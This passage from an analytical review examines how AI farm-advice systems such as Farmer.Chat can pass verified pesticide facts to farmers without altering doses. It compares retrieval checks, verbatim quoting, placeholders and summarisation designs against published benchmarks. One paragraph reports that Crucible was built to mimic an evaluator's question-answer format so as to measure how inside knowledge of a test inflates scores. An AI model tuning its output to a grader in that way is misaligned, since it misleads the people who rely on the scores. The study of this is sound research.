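*AgroLLM* (Ravindran, Skarga-Bandurova and colleagues, 2026) kept a single writing model and added a check on its output. The system searches 19 agricultural textbooks and drafts an answer. A program then compares the draft's numbers and recommendations with limits and rules taken from the books, and any violation triggers a new draft. On 504 questions, GPT-4o Mini was 89.2% accurate in the basic set-up, 93.6% with RAG and 95.2% with RAG plus the check. The average response time rose from 0.3 to 11 seconds.

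The basic set-up is hard to interpret. Ravindran and colleagues describe it in one place as a model with no retrieval, but they label its results with the name of a search library. They also used passages fetched by RAG as reference answers, which may have favoured the versions with RAG, although they compared answers with the books manually as well. The check added 1.6 points, or about eight questions.

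In one example, the RAG version recommended 350 kg of nitrogen per hectare for wheat at early tillering, when the plant begins to form side shoots. The program rejected this because it exceeded the maximum of 300 kg, and the second draft gave 40 to 80 kg. A first draft of 250 kg would have passed, even though it is three times the top of the recommended range. To catch errors of that size, a limit has to be specific to the crop and its growth stage. When its search finds nothing, the system answers from the model's memory, and it has no protection against errors in that case.

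GPT-4o Mini's 89.2% accuracy on these textbook questions is far above its 26.2% recall on Digital Green's questions. A model's training data is more likely to include textbook knowledge than information about which products are approved in Bihar, and an accuracy score may not penalise an answer for leaving out the harvest interval. A team that tests direct generation only on textbook questions could badly overestimate how well the method will serve farmers.

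### What current models get wrong

Digital Green's baselines are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, seven others from 2024, and only Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 from 2025. The test questions are public, so anyone could run a late-2026 model on them. Until someone does, evidence on current models has to come from other subjects.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual knowledge with 6,000 questions in six fields. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that gives equal numbers of each scores zero. In the first results, from late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but scored 43, so it must have answered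 about 24% of the questions wrongly.

Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. By the same arithmetic, when Fable 5.1 could not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly seven times in ten instead of declining. The lowest such rate on the leaderboard is 1%, followed by 12% and 13%. But a low rate alone does not make a model useful. The 1% rate belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably scores so low because it declines almost everything.

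A team that prefers direct generation therefore cannot assume that the model that answers the most questions correctly will also decline the ones it would get wrong. The test also uses only short questions with one right answer. A model that declines to give a dose when asked for it directly might still include that dose in a longer reply about pests.

Current models struggle most with longer answers. Jung and colleagues took questions from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical research, and compared models' answers with the reviewers' conclusions. The models could search the web, but the team blocked access to the review itself. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score, 0.411, compared with a best of 0.337 when the benchmark first appeared. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.324 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.312. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, so the marking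 method explains little of the models' shortfall. Combining many trials is much harder than reporting a known dose, so these scores are not error rates for simple advice.

Access to the expert conclusion helped some models far more than search without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory, 0.297 with a search that excluded the review and 0.382 when it could find the review. GPT-5.1 gained very little, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with search than without it. A model with access to a checked answer still has to find it and report it properly.

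Many do not. OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, contradicted the review at least once in 50.8% of its answers, and Google's AI Overview did so in 56.3%, although both could reach the review. Only 3.0% and 5.5% of their individual facts were contradictions. Long answers simply give errors more chances to appear. Freeman and colleagues give the basic formula: if each of n statements is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

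pⁿ

GPT-5.1 with unrestricted search gave about 54 facts per answer, of which 4.3% contradicted the review. The formula predicts at least one contradiction in 91% of its answers. Jung and colleagues found contradictions in 84%, fewer than predicted because errors tend to cluster. At the same error rate, a reply with six facts would contain a contradiction about 23% of the time, which is a good reason to keep safety advice short.

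Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs of models at work. In 18 of them, the model made errors when combining its material, such as overstating weak evidence or inventing the size of an effect. Only six had errors in finding or choosing sources. A stitching layer has much less to combine, but it can still misreport the material it is given.

### The case for letting one model answer

Good advice often requires a conclusion that no stored fact contains. Suppose the farmer with planthoppers plans to harvest in ten days. The fact stage correctly supplies the imidacloprid dose and the rule against harvesting within 14 days of spraying. Together, these facts mean that the farmer should not use this product now. A stitching layer instructed to add nothing can only present both facts and leave the farmer to draw that conclusion. A strong model that answers directly could advise against spraying and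 discuss alternatives.

Experts cannot write an entry for every such case. Sixty crops with 20 pests each and five stages of growth make 6,000 combinations, and rain, nearby beehives and recent spraying add more. Direct generation also avoids the handover in which Freeman and colleagues' extraction step lost requirements. Today's models are much better than the ones Digital Green tested, so direct generation can probably now do better than its baselines did.

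Someone checking a reply against a list of facts can't easily tell an unsupported conclusion from a clever one. In Jung and colleagues' logs, models seem to go wrong most often when they weigh and combine evidence to draw a conclusion. For the most dangerous combinations, ordinary program code can do the weighing instead. If each pesticide record has a field for the harvest interval, and the system asks when the farmer plans to harvest, a program can withhold the product when the harvest is too soon, before any model writes the reply.

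Such rules cover only the combinations someone has foreseen. For other combinations, a capable model that sees both the verified facts and the farmer's whole question should do better than a small one that only rephrases a list. This would mean spending more on the writing stage than Digital Green does, and letting the model draw conclusions from the facts but not change a dose.

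## How much the stitching layer may rewrite

If a stitching layer may draw conclusions but must not change a dose, its designers have to define what counts as a change. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) distinguishes five degrees of rewriting by how each sentence of a reply logically relates to the source text it cites. The same definitions work for verified facts.

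### Five degrees of rewriting

Let F be the facts a sentence cites and R the sentence itself. F ⇒ R means R must be true if F is true, so R contains no information beyond F. F ⇔ R means each follows from the other, so they contain the same information. The table shows one record from the planthopper example worded in all five ways.

| Degree | Relation | The same fact in this form |
|---|---|---|
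| Extractive | R = F | Imidacloprid 17.8 SL for brown planthopper in rice: 0.5 ml per litre of water. No harvest within 14 days of spraying. |
| Quoted | F ⇔ R, with F word for word inside R | Here is the advice for your crop: "Imidacloprid 17.8 SL for brown planthopper in rice: 0.5 ml per litre of water. No harvest within 14 days of spraying." |
| Paraphrased | F ⇔ R | If brown planthopper attacks your rice, mix half a millilitre of imidacloprid 17.8 SL into each litre of water. After spraying, wait at least 14 days before you harvest. |
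| Entailed | F ⇒ R | For brown planthopper in rice, mix 7.5 ml of imidacloprid 17.8 SL into a 15-litre tank of water. |
| Abstractive | F ⇒ only the cited part of R | For brown planthopper in rice, mix 0.5 ml of imidacloprid 17.8 SL into each litre of water, or use neem oil, which works just as well. |

The entailed version saves the farmer from multiplying the dose by the size of the tank, but it leaves out the harvest interval. The definition allows this omission, since a sentence with less information than its source can still follow from it. An entailed reply therefore has perfect faithfulness but can have any level of coverage.

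Quoting and paraphrasing prevent that omission only within the facts that a sentence cites. If the store kept the dose and the harvest interval as separate facts, a reply could paraphrase the dose accurately and leave out the interval. A stitching layer therefore also needs a rule that every supplied fact must appear in the reply. Digital Green's instruction to preserve all quantities and add nothing comes closest to a request for paraphrase.

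### What readers gain and lose

Worledge and colleagues tested seven systems on 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and medical questions from the public. Five corresponded to the five degrees. GPT-4 wrote a quoted reply from passages of source text, then reworded that reply to produce the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. It did not see the original passages while rewording, so its task was much like a stitching layer's. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources and Google software found citations afterwards. The seventh was Google's Gemini chatbot.

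Thirty-one paid annotators rated the replies and checked the citations. As replies became more abstractive, their perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The usefulness figure probably comes from rescaled scores, because a 200% rise on the study's scale of 1 to 3 would mean going from the worst possible average to the best.

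These are also the extremes. The figures for utility and citations compare raw source passages with the system that added citations after GPT-4 had answered. Rewording quotes that the model already had in front of it did much less damage:

| Reply | Sentences without full support from their citations | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 9.7% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 11.3% | 60 |
| Entailed | 14.8% | 33 |
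| Abstractive | 23.8% | 38 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 56.5% | 34 |
| Gemini | 83.2% | 48 |

About two thirds of the failures in quoted replies were sentences with no citation at all, which a reader can see at once. A sentence whose citations support only part of it is harder to notice. Such sentences made up about 2.5% of the quoted replies, 6.6% of the paraphrased ones and 9.9% of the entailed ones. Some may just be missing a citation, because GPT-4 chose the citations for the reworded replies in a separate step. Annotators also took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one.

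Perceived utility differs from accuracy, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not have known whether an answer was right. The changes that raised perceived utility varied by question. Simpler wording helped when the request was to explain something to a third-grader. For medical questions, paraphrasing made little difference, while entailed replies scored higher, probably because they were shorter. Of the 25 quoted medical replies that got less than top marks, 20 were too long. Much of the benefit of rewriting medical replies therefore seems to have come from leaving things out, which can also remove a warning.

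The models in this study date from 2024. Newer ones would probably make fewer errors, but a person would still need extra time to check a reworded sentence against its source. The 2026 studies described below use newer models, but they test particular designs and do not repeat the comparison across all five degrees.

Worledge and colleagues recommend extractive or quoted replies where the stakes are high and the source text is already easy to read, such as when a lawyer is looking for relevant documents. Where the text needs simplifying for a layperson, they recommend paraphrased or entailed replies, checked by an expert. Farm advice needs this simplifying, but agronomists cannot check every message. Worledge and colleagues also suggest mixing degrees of rewriting within one reply, so that the system quotes the critical information and the model words the rest more freely, which is more practical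 for a service with millions of queries.

### Keeping critical text away from the model

The surest way to stop a language model from altering a dose is to have ordinary software put the dose into the reply. In deterministic quoting, the model chooses what to quote and a database supplies the words. Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, describes a simple version:

1. Software splits the source documents into short passages and gives each one a unique reference.
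2. A search finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with their references.
3. The model writes a reply, marking where each quotation belongs and which reference it comes from.
4. Software discards the model's version of the quotation, looks up the reference and inserts the stored passage. If the reference does not exist, the quotation is invalid.
5. The screen shows quotations on a blue background, so that users can tell them from the model's own text.

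Invetech compared this with ordinary RAG on 60 questions. None of the quotations contained hallucinations, as the design guarantees. The hallucination rate in the surrounding text fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven replies to one. The drop is encouraging, but could be chance with so few questions. The quoted material was relevant in 92% of replies, so about one in twelve quoted something unhelpful. Willison (2024), who drew attention to the technique on a software blog, also warns that the model may pick a misleading quotation or get the accompanying text wrong.

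Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, let the model write even less. Their open-source system, Verbatim RAG, has one model select sentences from the source and another draft a template for the answer. Software then inserts the selected sentences unchanged. In a contest on questions about hospital records, the system scored 42.0% overall, against 30.7% for the organisers' baseline. It found 57% of the essential sentences, compared with the baseline's 22%. But only 48% of the sentences it cited were essential, compared with 72% for the baseline.

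According to the project page for KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, its responses are composed entirely of exact passages. The contest entry, however, had to keep answers within 75 words, so a model often had to summarise the filled template, and the resulting text was no longer verbatim.

The template can also mislead. In an example from Kovács and colleagues, it introduces a list of reasons for an emergency operation on a ruptured aorta, and one of the reasons listed is that the patient's wound is healing well. That sentence is copied exactly from the medical record, but the heading above it turns it into a reason for the operation. A farm reply could go wrong in the same way if a model wrote "safe for all your vegetables" above a correct dose for rice.

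With line selection, the reply contains none of the model's own text. Software numbers the lines of a document, the model returns the numbers of the relevant lines, and software copies those lines into the reply. *Clean & Clear* (2025) tried this on hospital guidelines, using an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. A larger test followed in June 2026.

### SafeLLM's test on clinical guidelines

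*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) used questions on three sets of UK guidelines. Clinicians wrote 96 questions on short acute-care protocols from University College London Hospital and 50 on longer guidelines, mostly about cancer care, from an NHS trust in Somerset. GPT-4o Mini generated another 500 on national guidelines from NICE, which average more than 5,000 words each, and human experts reviewed these questions.

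In every case a model first picked the guideline that best fitted the question. The team then compared four main ways of getting an answer out of it:

- **Copying:** the model writes out, word for word, the fewest lines that fully answer the question.
- **Line selection:** the model returns the numbers of as many relevant lines as it can find.
- **Safety-focused extraction:** the model copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question, and labels each as an answer, a required detail or critical to safety.
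- **Draft first:** one model call answers from memory, as a junior doctor might, and a second copies as many guideline sentences as possible that support, extend or correct the draft.

The table gives recall and precision for medical terms, measured against the reference answers. The London results are for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the NICE results are for GPT-5 mini.

| Method | London: recall | London: precision | London: words | NICE: recall | NICE: precision | NICE: words |
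|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 85% | 80% | 45 | 92% | 63% | 69 |
| Line selection | 95% | 56% | 109 | 94% | 21% | 441 |
| Safety-focused | 82% | 74% | 45 | 96% | 47% | 91 |
| Draft first | 88% | 44% | 118 | 97% | 28% | 193 |

Line selection recovered the most terms from the short London protocols. On the NICE guidelines, the draft-first method recovered slightly more terms than line selection with less than half the text. Line selection returned an average of 441 words there, compared with 28 in the reference answers. In the Somerset set, recall was only 50% to 62% for all four methods. Clinicians had written those reference answers in their own words, so even a good extract would share fewer terms with them.

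Direct copying had the highest F1 on all three sets, although the paper's abstract describes all the other methods as outperforming it. That description holds at most for recall, and even on recall, safety-focused extraction scored lower than copying on the London and Somerset sets.

Three clinicians from the research team then rated the line-selection and safety-focused answers to the 96 London questions. Of the safety-focused answers, 16.7% had major omissions and another 18.8% had minor ones. For example, an answer on treating pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, named the main drugs but left out the one that protects the stomach and the follow-up with a cardiologist. The prompt specified safety-critical sentences, but also the smallest possible set. Users are unlikely to notice such gaps. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026)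 describes omission as a silent failure and reports a rate of 13.2% in AI replies about mental health, higher than the rate of hallucinations. Those omissions were concentrated in replies to people in crisis.

Line selection produced no major omissions, and minor omissions in 8.3% of answers. The tradeoff was unnecessary material in 29% of answers, about twice the rate of the safety-focused method. With only 96 questions, the true rate of major omissions could be as high as about 3%. The absence of major omissions is also hard to reconcile with the four line-selection answers that the clinicians judged irrelevant, since an irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the user needed.

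It is hard to tell why line selection omitted so little, because the methods' prompts differed. The line-selection prompt told the model to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include any it was unsure about. The draft-first prompt also asked for the maximum, and that method had high recall too. The copying and safety-focused prompts asked for the minimum. Returning line numbers stops a model from altering the text but should not make it much better at finding relevant lines, so the instruction to include more probably explains much of the gain. A designer could give the same instruction to a model that copies or paraphrases.

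Ive and colleagues present extraction as an alternative to rewriting, but they did not test rewriting. Every method they compared gives the user guideline text, so the study cannot show whether line selection is safer than a paraphrase by a current model, or how much less readable it is. They also do not report how often the copying method changed the wording, which would have shown how much protection the line numbers add.

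### Templates and placeholders

Hand-written templates keep the wording under an expert's control but take a lot of work. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a system that avoids most of that work by having a language model write a new template for every reply.

The model receives the facts as labelled fields. Where the reply needs a value, the model writes the field's name, and software replaces it with the stored value. A planthopper reply might read "Mix DOSE of PRODUCT into each litre of water, and do not harvest for WAIT days." Software would then insert 0.5 ml, imidacloprid 17.8 SL and 14. The model can also write a calculation for the software to carry out, such as DOSE × 15 for a 15-litre tank. This is as convenient as the entailed version in the first table, but doesn't rely on the model to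 multiply correctly.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the placeholders in reports on 20 basketball games. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 99% pointed to the right field. A program that searched the finished text for values matching the data identified the right field only 35% to 46% of the time. The same number can occur in several fields. In a pesticide record, for example, 14 could be a harvest interval in one part and the age of a seedling in another.

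The placeholders also record where each value came from. In a test with 60 people, readers took 20% less time to decide whether a report contained an error when they could hover over a number to see its source, but they were no more accurate. Faster checking would help an agronomist who reviews replies, but would not by itself make the review more reliable.

Nothing protects the words around a placeholder. If the model wrote "Mix DOSE into every 10 litres", the software would insert the correct 0.5 ml, and the spray would be ten times too weak. Storing "0.5 ml per litre of water" as a single value prevents that error, but a model can still put the right value in a false sentence, for instance by telling the farmer to harvest within 14 days instead of waiting 14 days.

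Models sometimes name a field that does not exist, and SymGen then prints "undefined". In the tests on biographies and basketball reports, up to 4% of outputs had at least one such error. Weaker models had more trouble with the format in general. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 94% of the time in ordinary prose but 66% with placeholders, while GPT-4 fell only from 94% to 88%. Current models should handle the format better, but a system for pesticide advice should still block any reply with an unfilled field.

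Placeholders also let a program check, before filling them in, that the reply contains every field on a required list, such as the dose and the harvest interval. This is much easier than checking whether a free paraphrase has kept the same facts.

### Summarising groups of facts

Some systems allow more rewriting but do it in small steps. In *GINGER* (Łajewska and Balog, 2025), a model marks the key pieces of information in the retrieved passages. Software groups the pieces that concern the same aspect of the question and ranks the groups. A model then summarises each of the top groups in one sentence of about 35 words. These sentences may read awkwardly together, so a final model call smooths them into a fluent reply, with instructions not to change or add information. *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) describes a version of GINGER with the same last step.

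Summarising one group at a time gives the model fewer facts to confuse. But the smoothing call works on all the sentences at once, so it could attach a dose from one sentence to a product in another.

Łajewska and Balog tested GINGER on 301 questions, measuring the share of vital facts that each reply contained. GINGER reached 57% with 20 source passages, up to 400 words and no smoothing step. GPT-4 reached 44% in a single call, with only five passages and about 100 words. When GINGER was also given five passages and was limited to three sentences, it reached 38% with smoothing and 36% without. Much of its advantage over the single call may therefore come from having more passages and longer replies.

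They conclude from the small difference between 36% and 38% that a model can smooth the text without making it less faithful to the sources. The score does not support that conclusion, because it is a form of recall and doesn't measure whether the model added anything false. The test is some evidence that smoothing doesn't lose vital facts, at least in three-sentence replies.

*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Crucible, a system that builds a list of questions and answers from the retrieved documents and extracts self-contained sentences that address them. It then assembles the sentences with the highest extraction confidence into a report, citing the source document for each one. Dietz and colleagues found that Crucible substantially outperformed GINGER on the recall and density of key facts and on how well its citations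 supported the text.

Part of that lead may come from how the system was built. According to a companion paper, *Insider Knowledge* (2026), the team built Crucible to imitate the kind of question-and-answer pairs that the evaluation software uses, to see how far inside knowledge of a test can raise scores. Working from a list of questions is still a good idea for safety advice. Agronomists could write the list, with entries such as "How long must the farmer wait before harvest?", and the system could hold back any reply that leaves one unanswered.

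### How exact copies can still mislead

A model that copies text exactly can still choose the wrong text. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied Verbatim RAG to research papers and measured how well models choose what to quote. They marked the relevant text in 100 passages that a search had returned for 20 queries, and 53 of the passages contained nothing relevant. The best system, a small model trained for the task, had a word-level F1 of 53.6%, compared with 48.7% for the best general-purpose language model.

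The small model quoted nothing from 60 of the passages. Of the words it did quote, 65% were relevant, but it missed more than half of the relevant words. With a prompt that encouraged longer extracts, Mistral Small found 73% of the relevant words, but only 34% of what it quoted was relevant. Recski and colleagues concede that deciding what is relevant was difficult and subjective, and they could not properly measure agreement between annotators, so some of the apparent errors may be differences in judgment. Choosing from a fact store should be easier because each record has fixed boundaries, though the system can still pick the record for the wrong crop.

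Quoting exact words out of context can also change their meaning. Worledge and colleagues found three faulty citations among 1,383 in quoted replies, and all three took a quotation out of context. One reply quoted an exam question about property rights in India and presented as fact a statement that students were supposed to judge true or false. The error rate was low, but the sources were mostly ordinary prose. This mistake is far more likely with a store that contains fragments like "apply early morning".

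Finally, the user may not understand the text. Worledge and colleagues examined quoted replies that had scored below the maximum on third-grader questions. They found that 72% were in an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral" and "synodical". Many farmers may have as much trouble with "17.8 SL". An exact copy of an English record is no use to someone who reads only Hindi, and translating it on the spot is another form of rewriting. It is safer to have an expert approve a translation once, store it with the record and copy from that.

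### Choosing a design

For pesticide advice, placeholders look like the best compromise. Software would fill them with the product, the dose with its unit, and the harvest interval. Experts would approve fixed sentences for the main warnings in each language. The model would write only the text that connects these parts and relates them to the farmer's question, so reviewers should look for errors there. If a reply has an unfilled or missing field, the system can send the approved record unchanged, much as Project Hermes falls back on its original template.

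The table compares this option with the others. None of the studies tested all of these designs side by side, so the entries for readability and cost are rough judgements.

| Design | Guarantee | Readability | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line selection | Every line is an exact copy | As clear as the source, but often long | Low: the model writes only line numbers | Wrong or missing lines; wording the user cannot follow |
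| Deterministic quoting | Quotations are exact copies | Good, if users can tell quotations from commentary | Slightly more than ordinary RAG | Errors in the commentary; irrelevant quotations |
| Verbatim RAG | Inserted sentences are exact copies, unless a model shortens the answer | Fair: source sentences under a heading | Low: a small model can select the sentences | A misleading heading; missed sentences |
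| Hand-written templates | Experts have approved everything except the inserted values | Clear but repetitive | High to write, very low to run | Wrong template or record; situations nobody foresaw |
| Placeholders (SymGen) | Inserted values match the stored ones | Good | One or two model calls | Wrong field; false wording around a correct value |
| Grouped summaries with smoothing (GINGER) | None, only an instruction to add nothing | Good | Several model calls | Facts altered, merged or dropped in either rewriting step |
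| Assembled sentences (Crucible) | Each sentence has a source to check | Fair: the sentences may not flow | Several model calls | Poor selection; sentences that mislead side by side |
| Free paraphrase of verified facts | None | Very good | One model call | Changed, missing or added facts anywhere in the reply |

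## What a conversational instruction asks the stitching layer to add

A system that sends the approved record unchanged cannot alter the dose, but the farmer may not understand it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 800 farmers who had used one of five AI advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including Farmer.Chat. Satisfaction was high, but a third found the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to have trouble. The share among all smallholders is probably higher, because 30% of respondents had been to university or a similar institution.

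These services already used language models to write their replies, so a conversational style doesn't guarantee understanding, but it can help. Kissan-Dost is a WhatsApp chatbot that explains readings from farm sensors. Its users found the chat easier to follow than dashboards, whatever their level of literacy (*Kissan-Dost*, 2026). The benefit may be smaller for farm advice, because six short facts about a pesticide are easier to read than a dashboard of sensor data.

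*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a large randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, shows that a model can answer well without helping people make better decisions. The researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while others used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted them did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the group without them, and were no more likely than that group to choose the right course of action.

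The team read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Users also overlooked good suggestions, since the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of all conversations. Newer models may ask better questions, but a stitching layer that only rewords a list of facts can't recover a detail the farmer never gave, so the system has to ask for it before selecting the facts.

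People also need to trust good advice more than bad, and the voice of a reply affects whether they do. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of four chatbots that gave the same advice. One was neutral, one cited what most local health workers do, one told a colleague's story, and one spoke for the health department. The workers liked the colleague's story best and chose it over the official voice in 90% of direct comparisons, but they often followed it even when the advice was wrong. They liked the official voice least but were better at telling right advice from wrong when they read that version. The study recorded only about 15 decisions for each combination of voice, difficulty and correctness, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

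The researchers had invented the colleagues' stories and the local statistics, and they told the participants so afterwards. A stitching model that writes like a neighbour might also invent stories and statistics, but nobody would tell the farmer they were made up.

Farmers act on what they read. Sharma's article for the Rockefeller Foundation, *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*, describes a woman who asked Farmer.Chat about pests on her lemon crop and followed its advice. The foundation supports the app, which has now received more than 10 million queries and works in 15 languages.

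### Conflicting instructions in the stitching prompt

Digital Green's stitching prompt forbids information beyond the supplied facts but also requires several things that the facts may not contain. The table compares these requirements with the six facts for the planthopper question.

| Instruction | What the six facts provide |
|---|---|
| Explain why as well as what | A reason for spraying at the base of the plants, but none for the time of day or the 14-day wait |
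| Connect the advice to conditions in Bihar | Nothing |
| Include practical examples | Nothing |
| Describe the benefits | Nothing |
| Give practical tips | The time of day and the precautions |
| Leave no jargon unexplained | No explanation of "17.8 SL" |
| Write 150 to 300 words | 58 words |

The shortest permitted reply therefore needs 92 words that are not in the facts. Greetings and connecting phrases can supply some of them. Singh and colleagues print a full reply with a greeting, headings, a referral and good wishes for the crop, but it is only about 125 words long. To reach the minimum, a model would have to repeat itself or add content.

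The paper's version of the prompt doesn't rank these instructions, so the model has to choose which to follow when they conflict. Singh and colleagues also describe "automatic safety precautions" as part of the stitching layer's job, which is hard to reconcile with adding nothing.

The extension-officer persona may also lead farmers to trust replies as if an officer had checked them. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a survey of 36 Ghanaian farmers, respondents strongly agreed that knowing an extension officer had checked an AI draft increased their trust in it. Digital Green's stitching model writes in an officer's voice, but no officer has read the reply.

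Digital Green could remove most of the conflict by dropping the minimum length and putting explanations in the fact store. An agronomist could record, next to the advice, why a farmer should spray in the evening or how a recommendation applies in Bihar. Digital Green could then prompt the model to give a reason only if the record contains one.

### What the planthopper replies add

Singh and colleagues include a bad reply to show what the stitching layer must not do. The reply suggests neem oil and natural predators such as spiders and dragonflies, none of which appear in the supplied facts.

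But the short reply that the paper presents as a good example also goes beyond the facts printed with it. Where those facts have "cooler hours" and "protective clothing", the reply has early morning or late evening, gloves and a mask. It adds that the young insects cluster at the base of the plants. The longer list of facts in the paper's appendix includes all these details, so the example probably just uses a shortened list. A designer who copied the example into a prompt would still be teaching the model to fill in such details itself.

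Such additions would sometimes be dangerous. "Cooler hours" could reasonably mean early morning, but the paper's advice for dimethoate on mustard is to spray in the evening to protect pollinators. Naming gloves and a mask can also make advice less complete, because a farmer may assume no other protective clothing is required.

The full reply adds that spraying in cooler hours gives "better effectiveness", but the facts include no reason for the timing. That reason is plausible, but a model that also gave it for the mustard advice would hide the risk to pollinators, and a farmer might then accept a slightly weaker spray at midday. The instruction to explain "why" invites this kind of error because a model can easily write a plausible reason that is hard for the reader to question.

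### Should the model be free to add referrals and precautions?

The full reply's referral to an extension officer is very unlikely to have come from a golden fact, because Digital Green's extraction prompt discards such advice. The team's scoring rubric rewards replies that encourage farmers to consult an expert, so the stitching model in effect gets credit for restoring referrals that extraction removed from the experts' answers.

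A good reason to allow such additions is that Digital Green's fact stage misses about half of the experts' facts, and some of the missing ones will be precautions. If the list omits gloves, a stitching model that adds nothing will write a reply about spraying insecticide that doesn't mention them, and almost any agronomist would prefer a reply that does.

The model would have to judge which additions are harmless, which is difficult. "Wait a week before harvesting" is dangerous if the correct interval is 14 days, even though it sounds cautious. Referrals can be wrong too. In a study that Bean and colleagues ran in the UK, a model told one participant to call part of a US phone number and also recommended Australia's emergency number.

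Even a correct referral to an extension worker may not help the farmer. According to Sharma, a single extension worker serves more than 5,000 farmers in many parts of India. A case study of Farmer.Chat by ISDM, an Indian school of development management, reports that farmers with little land are less likely to own smartphones, so they ask frontline extension workers, who use the app for them. The person reading a recommendation to consult an extension officer may therefore already be an extension worker.

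A stitching layer that is allowed to add helpful content can also add much more than precautions. An early version of Farmer.Chat drew only on curated expert material, and Sharma reports that it failed to answer many questions. Someone quoted in the ISDM case study explains that the app can now recommend another pesticide even if the curated material does not contain the answer. Farmers need that answer, but a new pesticide recommendation needs an expert's approval far more than a reminder about gloves does.

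### A fixed set of safety statements

A better solution is to have software add the precautions, using expert-approved sentences as in the placeholder design. Rules would determine which sentences a reply needs. Any reply with a pesticide dose would include the sentences on protective clothing and storage. If a question has no verified answer, the reply would refer the farmer to a contact for their district, taken from a maintained list.

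| | Model adds precautions freely | Software adds approved statements |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | New in every reply | Approved once in each language |
| Phone numbers and contacts | May come from the model's memory | Come from a list that someone maintains |
| Why a precaution might be missing | The model did not think of it | No rule covers the situation |
| Fit with the question | Usually good | Sometimes repetitive or irrelevant |
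| How to check it | Judge each added sentence | Compare the text with the approved version |

Approved statements would also make the ban on new information enforceable. The stitching model would not need to write its own precautions, so a reviewer could treat any it wrote as errors.

General statements must not contradict advice about a particular product. If one pesticide requires more protection than a simple mask, that requirement belongs in the product's record and should replace the general statement.

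Repetition is the main disadvantage. A farmer who sees the same four warnings after every question may stop reading them, and a text message or phone call has little room for them. The system should therefore put the product's own warnings first and add only the general statements that apply.

Most of the services that Collis and colleagues describe compose replies in English and then translate them by machine, and their phone services also convert the text to speech. If the software inserts an approved English warning before translation, the translation program will reword it, so the software should insert the approved Hindi or Swahili version after translation.

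### What the safety scores measured

Singh and colleagues tested three small models as stitching layers. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings out of 5 for overall conversational quality and for one of its six parts, safety.

| Stitching model | Conversational quality | Safety | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 3.44 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.21 | 3.72 | 8.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 4.54 | 3.98 | 15.7% |
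| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.62 | 4.10 | 19.2% |

The paper's text describes the 19.2% as Gemma's gain in conversational quality. That must be a mistake, because the table has no conversational score without stitching, and the rise in safety from 3.44 to 4.10 is 19.2%.

The safety score is a poor measure of whether the advice is safe. The rubric rewards precautions, encouragement to consult local experts, references to extension services, and the use of general chemical categories rather than brand names. The judge has no verified facts to check against, so it could give a high score to a reply that recommended 5 ml of imidacloprid per litre and also advised wearing gloves and visiting the extension officer.

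Singh and colleagues' examples show how much the referral affects the safety score. Two replies about yellowing rice recommend the same amounts of urea and ferrous sulphate. The friendly reply, which ends by suggesting an extension officer, scores 5 for safety. The other, a terse list, scores 2, with the comment that it contains no advice on where to seek further help.

The preference for chemical categories can conflict with safety. The 0.5 ml dose is correct only for "imidacloprid 17.8 SL", so if a model replaced that name with "a systemic insecticide" to suit the rubric, the farmer could apply the dose to the wrong product. Avoiding brand names is reasonable because they vary from place to place and may amount to advertising, but this name is a chemical and its strength. A different part of DG-Eval gives credit for naming the chemical, so the two measures conflict.

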